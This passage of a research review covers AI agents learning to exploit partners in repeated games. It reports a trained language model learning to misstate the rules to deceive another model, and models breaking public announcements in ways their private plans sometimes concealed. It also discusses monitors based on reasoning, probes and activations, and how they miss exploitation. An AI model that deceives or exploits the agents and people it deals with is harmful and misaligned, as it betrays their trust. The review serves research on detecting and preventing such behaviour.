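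Training lasted 200 to 300 rounds of updates, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They then had each trained pair play 100 more games.

| Pair | First player's average per round | Second player's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

These averages imply that the naive learner almost always cooperated, while the shaper defected in about 96% of rounds. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while its partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost zero. The result was similar when the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a running count of outcomes within each game did not help it exploit its partner, so that information alone doesn't explain the result.

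This went well beyond extortion. In this game, a partner can always average at least 1 by defecting. If it always cooperates and still averages 1, the other player must be cooperating in a third of rounds and earning 3.67. A shaper that averages 3.96 therefore depends on its partner missing a better reply. One likely reason the partner misses it is that a strongly cooperative learner is slow to discover that defecting earns more.

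If so, the exploitation might also be temporary. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured it soon after the shaper had almost stopped cooperating, and they didn't test whether the partner would eventually learn to defect. They also used one small model that couldn't reason or talk before it moved. Larger models might be harder to shape, or better at shaping others.

The same method could also help both players. The researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. The pair learned to cooperate, with the shaper averaging 5.88 and its partner 2.86. In a stag hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each because they usually hunted hare, while a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each. Shaping steers the partner's learning toward behavior that earns the shaper more reward, so whether the partner benefits depends on how the shaper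 is rewarded.

### Partners that adapt during a game

An agent can shape a partner even if the partner's weights don't change. Many sequence models, including language models, adapt to what they saw earlier in the same interaction, which researchers call in-context learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* tests whether this makes them exploitable, using 100-round games with payoffs T=2, R=1, P=0 and S=−1.

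In one experiment, a new agent trained against an agent that had learned to adapt to random partners and whose weights were then frozen. The new agent learned to extort it by rewarding cooperation just enough to make cooperating the frozen agent's best response.

The amount of exploitation depended on the learning algorithm. When both agents used a method that predicts how the game will continue and plans accordingly, the extorter averaged about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point for mutual cooperation, so this was exploitation only in the weak sense. When both used a standard policy-gradient method, the extorter averaged about 1.25. The experiments did not establish whether this extorter was better at extortion or its victim was easier to exploit.

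The ability to adapt lets an agent find the best reply to an unfamiliar partner, but it also gives that partner a way to control the agent's behaviour. An agent that always defected could not be extorted, but it would miss every chance to cooperate.

### When both players shape each other

When two fixed extorters play each other, both end up with the mutual-defection payoff, P. Extort-2, for example, enforces a gain over P twice as large as its partner's, and two copies can both meet that condition only if neither gains anything. They eventually defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

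Agents that learn can run into the same problem if each assumes that the other will give way. LOLA treats its partner as a naive learner even when the partner is also using LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. The harm is clearest in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. In the version Lu and colleagues used, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, and both lose 100 if they crash. Pairs of LOLA agents lost an average of 86 points because each kept going straight to teach the other to swerve.

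In the prisoner's dilemma, however, LOLA pairs usually cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that the agents' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time over 50 training runs, compared with 21% for naive learners. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins of either colour. When each LOLA agent had to estimate its partner's policy from the partner's moves, that share fell to about 60%.

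Meulemans and colleagues explain how agents that extort naive learners can come to cooperate with each other. An extorter rewards its partner for cooperating, so a partner that learns against it will cooperate more. If both players are extorters and both keep learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation. When the researchers took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, the agents shifted from extortion to cooperation.

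This also explains why LOLA works only when it looks a short way ahead. With a few steps of look-ahead, the imagined partner stays close to the real one, which is itself an extorter, so the agent learns to cooperate with it. As the number of steps grows, the imagined partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, and the agent learns to extort it instead. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents with 20 steps of look-ahead scored poorly. These agents still extorted new naive learners, so they hadn't simply learned to defect.

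The partners that an agent meets in training therefore largely determine what it learns:

| Training partners | What shaping agents learn in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | To extort them |
| Naive learners at first, then other shapers | To cooperate with other shapers |
| A mixture of naive learners and other shapers | To cooperate with other shapers and extort naive learners |
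| Other shapers only, starting from scratch | To defect |

Shapers need to train with naive learners to learn that their own behaviour can change a partner's. Shapers that meet only other shapers get no clear evidence of this and end up in mutual defection, like any pair of naive learners. Lu and colleagues relied on the same principle when they trained M-FOS against itself, starting with naive learners as partners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

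*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports a similar pattern for agents that adapt during a game. These agents learned to cooperate when they played half their games with one another and half with partners that had random fixed strategies. They learned to defect if the researchers removed the fixed partners, or if they could see who their partner was at the start of each game. Agents that could see this had no need to work out how their partner played, and a partner can't shape an agent that doesn't adapt to the partner's behaviour.

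But cooperation between extorters isn't always stable. When the researchers trained pairs of extorters with the standard policy-gradient method, the pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

Even when training produces cooperation, it may not extend to weaker partners. Meulemans and colleagues did not tell their agents who they were playing, but agents from the mixed group inferred this and cooperated with other shapers while extorting naive learners. In a two-player version of Clean Up, agents trained against naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning, and so collected more apples themselves. The naive learners also earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples and the players attacked each other less, so a naive learner that compared only its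 own rewards would have preferred the partner that exploited it.

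## Language models: exploitation learned in training and reasoned out in play

Unlike most of the learners described so far, which began with no inclination to cooperate, a language model begins with habits from human writing and from its developers' training. These habits are much more cooperative in some models than in others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models on ten cooperation games and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

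A language model that starts out cooperative can still come to exploit its partner. Training it on its own reward may gradually remove its tendency to cooperate, as happens in simpler learners. The model may also infer during play, without further training, that its partner will tolerate defection.

### Training on self-interest

Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played each other for ten rounds at a time, and each learned from its own reward alone. The learning rule was a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. It plays a group of games from the same starting conditions, and the baseline for each game is the average return of the others. The models played three games:

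- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the standard payoffs. The researchers left out the game's name and called the moves A and B, because the models had probably read about it.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. At least one type is worth more to one player than to the other.
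- **Trust-and-Split**, in which two players divide coins after exchanging one message each. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1.

In both splitting games, the players simultaneously propose how much to take for themselves. If their requests add up to more than is available, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

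Every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them first earned more than mutual defection yields, then drifted down towards that level. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would before their rewards collapsed. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play, so they never cooperated much.

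The known length of the games doesn't seem to explain this, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length.

### Small gains, large losses

Trust-and-Split is the most revealing of the three games because greed lowers payoffs so much in it. Each round has ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Two cooperative players tell each other their hands, and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins, so both average 50 if each wins half the time. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five, and both average 27.5.

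Suppose a greedy player meets a cooperative one. When the greedy player has the winning hand, it takes all ten coins, as it would under cooperation. When it has the losing hand, it takes five coins, worth a total of 5 to it and 50 to its partner. Compared with mutual cooperation, it gains 2.5 on average and its partner loses 25.

The researchers couldn't write fixed cooperators for a game with free conversation, so they trained some by rewarding each agent for the pair's total earnings. They then paired these cooperators with the greedy agents.

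| Pairing | Calculated averages | Measured averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 50 and 50 | 49.9 and 49.9 |
| Defector and cooperator | 52.5 and 25 | 50.6 and 17.5 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 and 27.5 | 27.5 and 27.5 |

The trained defector earned only 0.7 points more than it would have under mutual cooperation, so its behavior only just counts as exploitation under the strong definition. Its victim earned 32.4 points less than under mutual cooperation and 10 points less than under mutual defection. An observer who looked only at the defector's score would hardly notice the exploitation.

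The cooperators also did worse than the calculation predicts. If the defector asked for all ten coins every time, the measured averages imply that a cooperator with the winning hand got only about 3.4 coins instead of 5, so it must often have asked for too little. The greedy agents were honest about their hands when they played each other, so it isn't clear what misled the cooperators.

With the calculated payoffs, cooperating would be the best reply to tit-for-tat at any discount factor above 0.1. The models trained with a discount factor of 0.96 but still became greedy. Greed would have greatly reduced their returns against a partner that reciprocated, but none of the models had learned to reciprocate, and without reciprocation even a small gain from defecting is enough to make models greedy.

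### Learning to mislead a fixed partner

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They set the larger model to low reasoning effort and froze its weights, so it could not learn, unlike the partner that Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper exploited.

The smaller model did badly at first. Averaged over three runs, it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern, but exploitation began after about 150 steps.

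The trained agent did this partly by misstating the rules. In one type of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the trained agent had scissors. The agent claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, reasoning about the arithmetic of the split but not about whether its partner was deceiving it.

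The payoffs may explain why this agent learned to lie when the agents trained in self-play did not. A greedy partner asks for every coin whatever it hears, so lying to it achieves nothing. But if a partner adjusts its request to the message, a lie can get it to ask for nothing. With a losing hand, the liar then gets ten coins instead of five, which raises its average from 52.5 to 55 and lowers its partner's from 25 to 0.

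The agent learned to deceive without being told to. Its reward went up when a false claim worked, and the training update made similar claims more likely. More reasoning effort might have protected GPT-OSS-120B, and stronger models might not believe such a crude lie.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method first developed for small networks, to train language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. LOLA, the earlier method, requires an amount of computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the credit each move receives.

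An ordinary policy gradient credits a move with its advantage, which is the return that followed minus the baseline. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for its partner's. Advantage Alignment credits the agent's move with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)]

Here β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done recently. The added term rewards moves that help the partner if the agent has done well, and moves that hurt the partner if the agent has done badly.

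If β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was −2, a move that gives its partner an advantage of −2 receives added credit of 0.45 × (−2) × (−1.8) = 1.62. The agent therefore becomes more likely to retaliate after a bad round. If the earlier advantage had been +2, the same move would have lost 1.62 in credit. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although the reward doesn't specify that strategy.

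The strength, β, has to be right. If it is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, an agent can collect extra credit by doing badly itself, because its poor record and the harm to its partner both count as negative and their product is positive. The method also needs both players' rewards during training, but not afterwards. A developer can supply them when a model plays copies of itself, but usually not when it plays someone else's agent.

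The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in this way eight times on each game, with a different random seed each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and lost only the first round to a defector. The results for the other games were less clean:

| Game | Partner | Advantage Alignment agent | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
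| Split No-Comm | Another such agent | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Unconditional cooperator | 134 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Another such agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents lost little to defectors but took advantage of cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. This is exploitation only in the weak sense, because the agents would have earned more, 49.9, from mutual cooperation.

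In each splitting game, these averages include two failed runs out of eight, in which the agent ended up playing greedily. If those two agents treated cooperators as the ordinary defectors did, the other six would have averaged about 43 in Trust-and-Split, and their cooperative partners about 44. The failed runs could then account for all of the exploitation in that game. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives the six successful agents about 131 and their cooperative partners about 114. Mutual cooperation in that game yields about 128, so even the successful agents seem to have exploited cooperators slightly.

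That is unsurprising given how the agents trained. Each agent played half its games against its current self and half against older versions, and never met a partner built to cooperate unconditionally. It learned to avoid provoking partners that retaliate, which gives it little reason to avoid exploiting a partner that doesn't retaliate.

Without the extra term (β = 0), agents became greedy in every run of all three games. Removing the older versions mattered most in Split No-Comm, where agents also became greedy. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

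Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new, self-interested learner against them in Trust-and-Split. The new learner learned to cooperate, whereas the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit. This is good evidence that reciprocity protects a model from that kind of learner. But Advantage Alignment has worked only on Qwen-2.5 so far. With the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

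### Reasoning towards defection

A model can exploit a partner without this kind of training. In the game mentioned earlier, the model's weights never changed, yet it cooperated with an unconditional cooperator for seven rounds and defected for the other 23. Tirapongprasert and colleagues took that game from a set of 250 designed to show how a model's written reasoning leads to its move.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that moved at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt included the standard payoffs, up to ten rounds of history and a stated 70% chance of another round. In the prompt, the researchers also asked which action best served the model's long-run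 interest, so they had requested a self-interested answer.

They split the reasoning for each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five types its partner was and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. This produced two curves for every round, one for the model's belief about its partner and one for its intended action.

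In one round against the unconditional cooperator, the model restated the prompt for ten sentences, then wrote that its partner nearly always cooperated, and the belief curve began to rise. The curve fluctuated while the model went back over the history, and settled around the 34th sentence, when the model wrote that its partner had cooperated regardless of the model's own moves. The probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more sentences.

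Across all games against this partner, the belief reading settled at a median of 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the action reading at 98%. Some of the gap arose because the prompt required the model to state its action at the end. Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore tested whether a change in one reading predicted a later change in the other. For every partner, belief predicted action better than action predicted belief, and the difference was largest for the unconditional cooperator.

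The model usually worked out who it was playing and then decided to defect. When it misidentified the unconditional cooperator in the early rounds, its probability of defecting stayed around 10% to 20%. By the last ten rounds, it was almost certain of its partner's type and defected 98% of the time.

The results for the other partners complicate this explanation:

| Partner | Right about the partner, before and after reasoning | Probability of defecting, before and after reasoning |
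|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 29%, 65% |

Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against all four partners, including the random one, which it rarely recognised. Part of its defection against the unconditional cooperator may therefore have come from a general shift towards defecting that didn't depend on recognising an exploitable partner. This shift was a mistake against tit-for-tat, because with a 70% chance of another round, steady cooperation has an expected return of 10 and constant defection only 7.3.

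The model also had good reason to test its partner with a defection before it could be sure of the partner's type. At this discount rate, a single trial defection lowers the return by 0.1 against tit-for-tat and, if the model then keeps defecting, by about 2.7 against grim trigger. Discovering an unconditional cooperator can raise the return by more than 5. An early defection might therefore be a test rather than a decision to exploit, and the belief reading can help distinguish the two.

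The drift towards defection depends partly on the instructions. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models against fixed extortionate or generous strategies. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, while models trained to reason gave too much weight to immediate payoffs. A short reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models reciprocate more.

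### When a correct belief doesn't decide the move

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) give reason to doubt that a model's beliefs reliably lead to action. If they did, a monitor could watch for the moment when a model recognised an easy victim. Using three larger open models, of 20 to 70 billion parameters, they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from a model's internal activations, including the partner's probability of playing each move.

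In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions. A model's activations can therefore contain better information about its partner than its answers do. But the models often failed to use this information. Choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a particular belief, this had only a weak effect on the chosen action.

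A difference in prompting may reconcile the two studies. Sobotka and colleagues' standard prompt for repeated games asked for only a single letter, while the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned at length before choosing its move. Writing the belief down may allow it to affect the move. Sobotka and colleagues also found that beliefs placed in the prompt influenced actions more strongly than beliefs held only in the activations, though they didn't consistently improve payoffs.

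A probe that finds an accurate belief therefore shows that a model could exploit its partner, but not whether it will. Nobody appears to have repeated the sentence-by-sentence readings on a much stronger model, so we don't know whether the link between belief and action becomes stronger as models improve.

### What written reasons add

An agent may cooperate because it is unwilling to defect, because defecting would bring retaliation, or because it is waiting for a better moment to defect. Its written reasoning can sometimes reveal which of these applies when its moves alone can't. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes Meta's Llama 4 Scout during a traveller's dilemma in which both players had been cooperating. The model calculated that undercutting its partner would earn it 6 points and leave the partner with 2, then cited the risk that retaliation would start a downward spiral. This suggests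 that it would be more likely to undercut a partner that couldn't retaliate.

Reasons don't always give any warning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and more than half the time up to round nine, and never in the tenth and last. Its visible explanations mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, and switched to the language of strategy and defection in round ten. The vocabulary changed at the same time as the move, so counting words would have told an observer nothing in advance. A player that was building up trust in order to betray it would also write about trust. (The stated reasons of Kimi K2 Thinking, described earlier, did begin to change several rounds before it defected.)

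A more direct test is to ask a model for its plan before it acts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five for ten-round games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then chose its real action. The researchers counted how often agents that broke their announcements had already planned to do so.

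In the games where models broke the most announcements, their plans revealed the deception more than 90% of the time, so a monitor reading the plans would have caught nearly all of it. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2's plans revealed only 4.5% of its broken announcements, and the monitor would have missed almost all of them.

Even the high figures call for some caution because of how the agents were prompted. Each agent had to state separately what it intended to do and what it would tell the others, which probably made the two more likely to differ. It then saw its plan again before making its final choice. A plan the agent has just reread is likely to predict its action better than reasons written in ordinary use.

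Agents can also deceive without exploiting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five players split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. A group of Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements and still averaged 2.99, because they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. A detector that flags broken promises would have flagged this group constantly, even though nobody was being harmed.

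The reverse happened in mixed groups. A lone Llama agent tended to order cheaply when the others said they would, but the others then ordered expensively. The Llama agent earned an average of 0.82 with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. The majority earned more than under mutual defection but less than under mutual cooperation, so this is weak exploitation, although it hurt the Llama agent badly. The Llama agent lost even more when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else.

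When a GPT-5.2 or Claude agent joined a group of the other model, the agents at first promised to order cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced their expensive orders. Their trust in one another, which they rated from 1 to 5, rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but they cooperated no more than before, and every agent kept earning the mutual-defection payoff of 2.

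Xie and colleagues use a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score the reasons that agents give, and compare these scores with the agents' moves and messages. They argue that a model which states cooperative aims and then defects deserves attention even if its explanation only partly matches the computation behind its moves. This is a fair argument for investigating contradictions, but it gives no assurance about a model whose reasons and moves are both friendly for now, when a warning would be most useful.

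### Ideas that stay unwritten

A model's activations may contain traces of something it leaves out of its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for these traces with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal activation is pushing the model towards, whether or not the model writes them. At each position in the reasoning, they listed the 20 strongest candidates and searched them for groups of related words.

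One group consisted of "exploit" and its variants. In 73.9% of rounds, at least one of these words appeared among the candidates but never in the written reasoning. The words don't indicate who is exploiting whom, so they don't establish that the model was hiding a plan to exploit its partner. In the round that the researchers examined most closely, the model was playing tit-for-tat, and "exploit" appeared among the lens's candidates 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote of a concern that its partner was exploiting it.

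Matches were also easy to get, because a single appearance among 20 candidates, anywhere in a long piece of reasoning, was enough. The share of the reasoning that contained such words is a better measure. The researchers divided each round's text into 40 parts and found exploitation words in 22.7% of the parts when the partner always cooperated, 25.4% when it played randomly and 13.9% when it always defected.

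The difference between partners is real and fits the idea that these words are linked to a partner's vulnerability. But the words would be a poor way to detect exploitation. A partner that always defects can't be exploited, so its 13.9% is roughly the false-alarm rate, and the rate for the unconditional cooperator is less than twice that.

Changing a model's activations can show whether they affect its move. Chojnacki (2025) did this in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* with Gemma 2B, a small open model, in a short prisoner's dilemma whose moves were called "green" and "blue". Chojnacki used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Strengthening a feature associated with sacrifice lowered the average probability of defecting to 22%, and pushing the feature the other way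 raised that probability to 69%.

Internal features can therefore influence whether a model defects. But features for the colour words "green" and "blue" also had large effects, because those were the names of the moves. A feature that changes a model's choice may be unrelated to its attitude towards its partner, and a monitor built on such features could stop working if someone renamed the moves.

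## What payoffs and recorded moves reveal

A record of moves and payoffs is usually easier to get than written reasoning or activations, which exist only for some agents and may be hidden from an outside observer. Researchers compute many different scores from these records, and the same pair of players can look exploitative on one score and harmless on another.

### Payoffs and counts

Write r₁ for the agent's average payoff per round and r₂ for its partner's. Four common measures use only these averages:

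- **Total welfare** is r₁ + r₂. With the standard payoffs its maximum is 6, from mutual cooperation.
- **The payoff gap** is r₁ − r₂.
- **Equality**, in the form that Morri and colleagues use, is E = 1 − |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂). It is 1 if both players earn the same and 0 if one of them gets everything.
- **The payoff premium** is r₁ − R, the amount by which the agent beats mutual cooperation. The term comes from D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*.

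For groups of N players, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, base equality on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ rᵢ)

With two players the double sum counts the gap twice, so the formula reduces to the one above.

Other measures count moves. Let n be the number of rounds, n_DC the number in which the agent defected and its partner cooperated, and n_CC the number in which both cooperated. The share of all rounds in which the agent defects on a cooperator is n_DC / n. The exploit rate, n_DC / (n_DC + n_CC), is the same share among only the rounds in which the partner cooperated. Last-round defection is the share of games in which the agent defects in the final round.

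The table applies these measures to four pairings, with the agent named first.

| Measure | Always defect, always defect | Always defect, always cooperate | Always defect, tit-for-tat (100 rounds) | Extort-2, always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1.04, 0.99 | 3.5, 2.25 |
| Total welfare | 2 | 5 | 2.03 | 5.75 |
| Share of maximum welfare | 33% | 83% | 34% | 96% |
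| Payoff gap | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Payoff premium | −2 | 2 | −1.96 | 0.5 |
| Rounds defecting on a cooperator | 0% | 100% | 1% | 25% |
| Exploit rate | Undefined | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Last-round defection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Total welfare barely reflects Extort-2's exploitation of its partner. The pair earns 96% of the maximum, although the partner earns a quarter less than it would under mutual cooperation. Each time an agent defects on a cooperator, the pair's total drops only from 6 points to 5, so welfare can't fall below 83% as long as the partner keeps cooperating. Low welfare is a sign of mutual defection, in which neither agent exploits the other.

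Equality has the opposite weakness. Two players who always defect score a perfect 1, and the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat scores 0.98. The measure also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged but raises Extort-2's equality score from 0.78 to 0.95.

Negative payoffs are a bigger problem for the equality score. In Coins, a player that takes everything from a restrained partner averages 0.75 per coin while its partner averages −0.25, which gives a score of −1. If both take everything, the total is zero and the score is undefined. Morri and colleagues leave steps with a zero total out of their average. This is reasonable, but the average then doesn't cover periods when neither player earned anything.

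The agent that always defects has an exploit rate of 100% against both an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, that figure comes from a single round, because the partner never cooperates again. The share of all rounds that were exploited separates the two cases, but it can be low either because the agent cooperated or because its partner stopped cooperating. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

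In a population, the share also doesn't show which agents are exploited. Anastassacos and colleagues, for example, tracked how often each outcome occurred across all their agents. The share can be the same whether the same few agents always lose or all the agents take turns losing.

Together, the payoff premium and the partner's average directly measure exploitation under the strong definition. D'Arcangelo and colleagues used the premium to study people in a game where only one of the two roles gains by defecting on a cooperator. Players met a new partner every round. In the tempted role, 10 of 29 players earned a premium when partners could see how often they had cooperated in the past, compared with none of 27 when partners could see only their last move. A player can build a reputation by cooperating most of the time and still profit by defecting in the remaining rounds, but only if partners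 can see the overall rate.

Calculating the premium requires knowing R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. A matrix game specifies R, but in a game like Clean Up, observers have to work out what cooperation would have earned, and they often measure the equality of payoffs instead.

### Unequal pay without exploitation

In Clean Up, only picking apples earns points, so if one agent cleans the river while the other picks, their payoffs will be very unequal. The payoffs alone don't show whether the picker is exploiting the cleaner.

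Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a hard version of this game in which the cleaning tool failed half the time. They compared several kinds of reward, with ten training runs for each, and measured equality of cleaning with the same formula as equality of payoffs.

| What each agent was trained to maximise | Pair's points per 1,000 steps | Equality of pay | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
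| The pair's average reward | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Its own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 |
| A mixture that values the partner's reward and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

When each agent's reward was the pair's average, every run ended with one cleaner and one picker. The equality score was 0.06, which means the picker got about 97% of the points. But both agents were trained on the same reward, so by that standard the cleaner lost nothing to the picker. The same could be true of two robots that belong to one company and divide their work this way.

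The agents trained on their own rewards also split into a cleaner and a picker in every run. Their points were divided more equally, with about 83% going to the picker, but exploitation is more plausible in this pair because each agent kept its own points, roughly 100 for the picker and 20 for the cleaner. Ranking the pairs by equality alone would therefore single out the wrong one. In the pairs trained on the mixture, which nearly always shared the cleaning, each agent averaged about 155. If that is the cooperative baseline, the picker gained from its partner's cleaning but scored less than it would have by cooperating, which is exploitation in the weak sense.

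Unequal rewards also do not show whether a division of labour is efficient. Morri and colleagues point out that total reward may be highest when one agent cleans and the other picks in their smaller version of the game. Agents trained there with QMIX, a method that trains agents on their total reward, earned a high total with very unequal individual rewards. In Wei and colleagues' version, the agents trained on the pair's average earned 42% less than those trained on the mixture, so specialising was wasteful.

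Counting each agent's work as well as its reward at least shows which agents worked without reward. It doesn't show whether those agents had a claim to a share of the points. That depends on who owns the points, which is determined by how people use the agents rather than by how the agents played.

### Recovering a strategy from its moves

Payoffs describe one pairing, and very different agents can produce the same payoffs. Against a partner that always defects, Extort-2 and an agent that always defects end up averaging 1, but they would treat a more cooperative partner differently. To predict how an agent might treat other partners, an observer has to estimate its strategy.

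The usual method is to sort the rounds by outcome and count how often the agent cooperated in the next round. This gives four probabilities: p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, where the first letter is the agent's last move and the second is its partner's. An agent that exploits a partner who keeps cooperating tends to have a low p_DC, because it keeps defecting after rounds in which it defected and its partner cooperated.

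Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, go a step further and measure how close these four probabilities are to those of an extorter. They rely on Press and Dyson's result that, for an exact extorter, the four probabilities (minus 1 in the two cases that follow the agent's own cooperation) equal

a(own payoff − P) + b(partner's payoff − P)

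for some pair of numbers a and b. The extortion ratio χ is −b/a. With the standard payoffs, the four equations are

p_CC − 1 = 2a + 2b

p_CD − 1 = −a + 4b

p_DC = 4a − b

p_DD = 0

Estimates from real play almost never satisfy all four equations, so Knight and colleagues use least squares to find the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. An agent looks extortionate if the remaining error is small and the best-fitting χ is above 1.

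One example is a 20-round game between Extort-2 and a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting. No round follows the last, so the game yields 19 observations.

| Last round (Extort-2's move first) | Times it occurred | Times Extort-2 then cooperated | Estimate | True probability | Best extortionate fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 100% | 89% | 85% |
| Cooperated, partner defected | 5 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
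| Defected, partner cooperated | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 33% | 47.5% |
| Both defected | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best fit has a = 0.08 and b = −0.155, which gives χ = 1.94. This is close to the true value of 2, even though the estimates are poor, particularly the 20% that should be 50%. The fitted probabilities differ from the estimates by 15, 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the sum of squared errors is 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0425.

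With the standard payoffs, the least-squares calculation simplifies to

error = (1 − 3p_CC + 2p_CD + 2p_DC)² / 17 + p_DD²

This makes it easy to work out the scores of familiar strategies when all four probabilities are known:

| Strategy | p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD | Error | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | −2.9 |
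| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 16 |
| Coin-tosser | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.24 | 0.06 |

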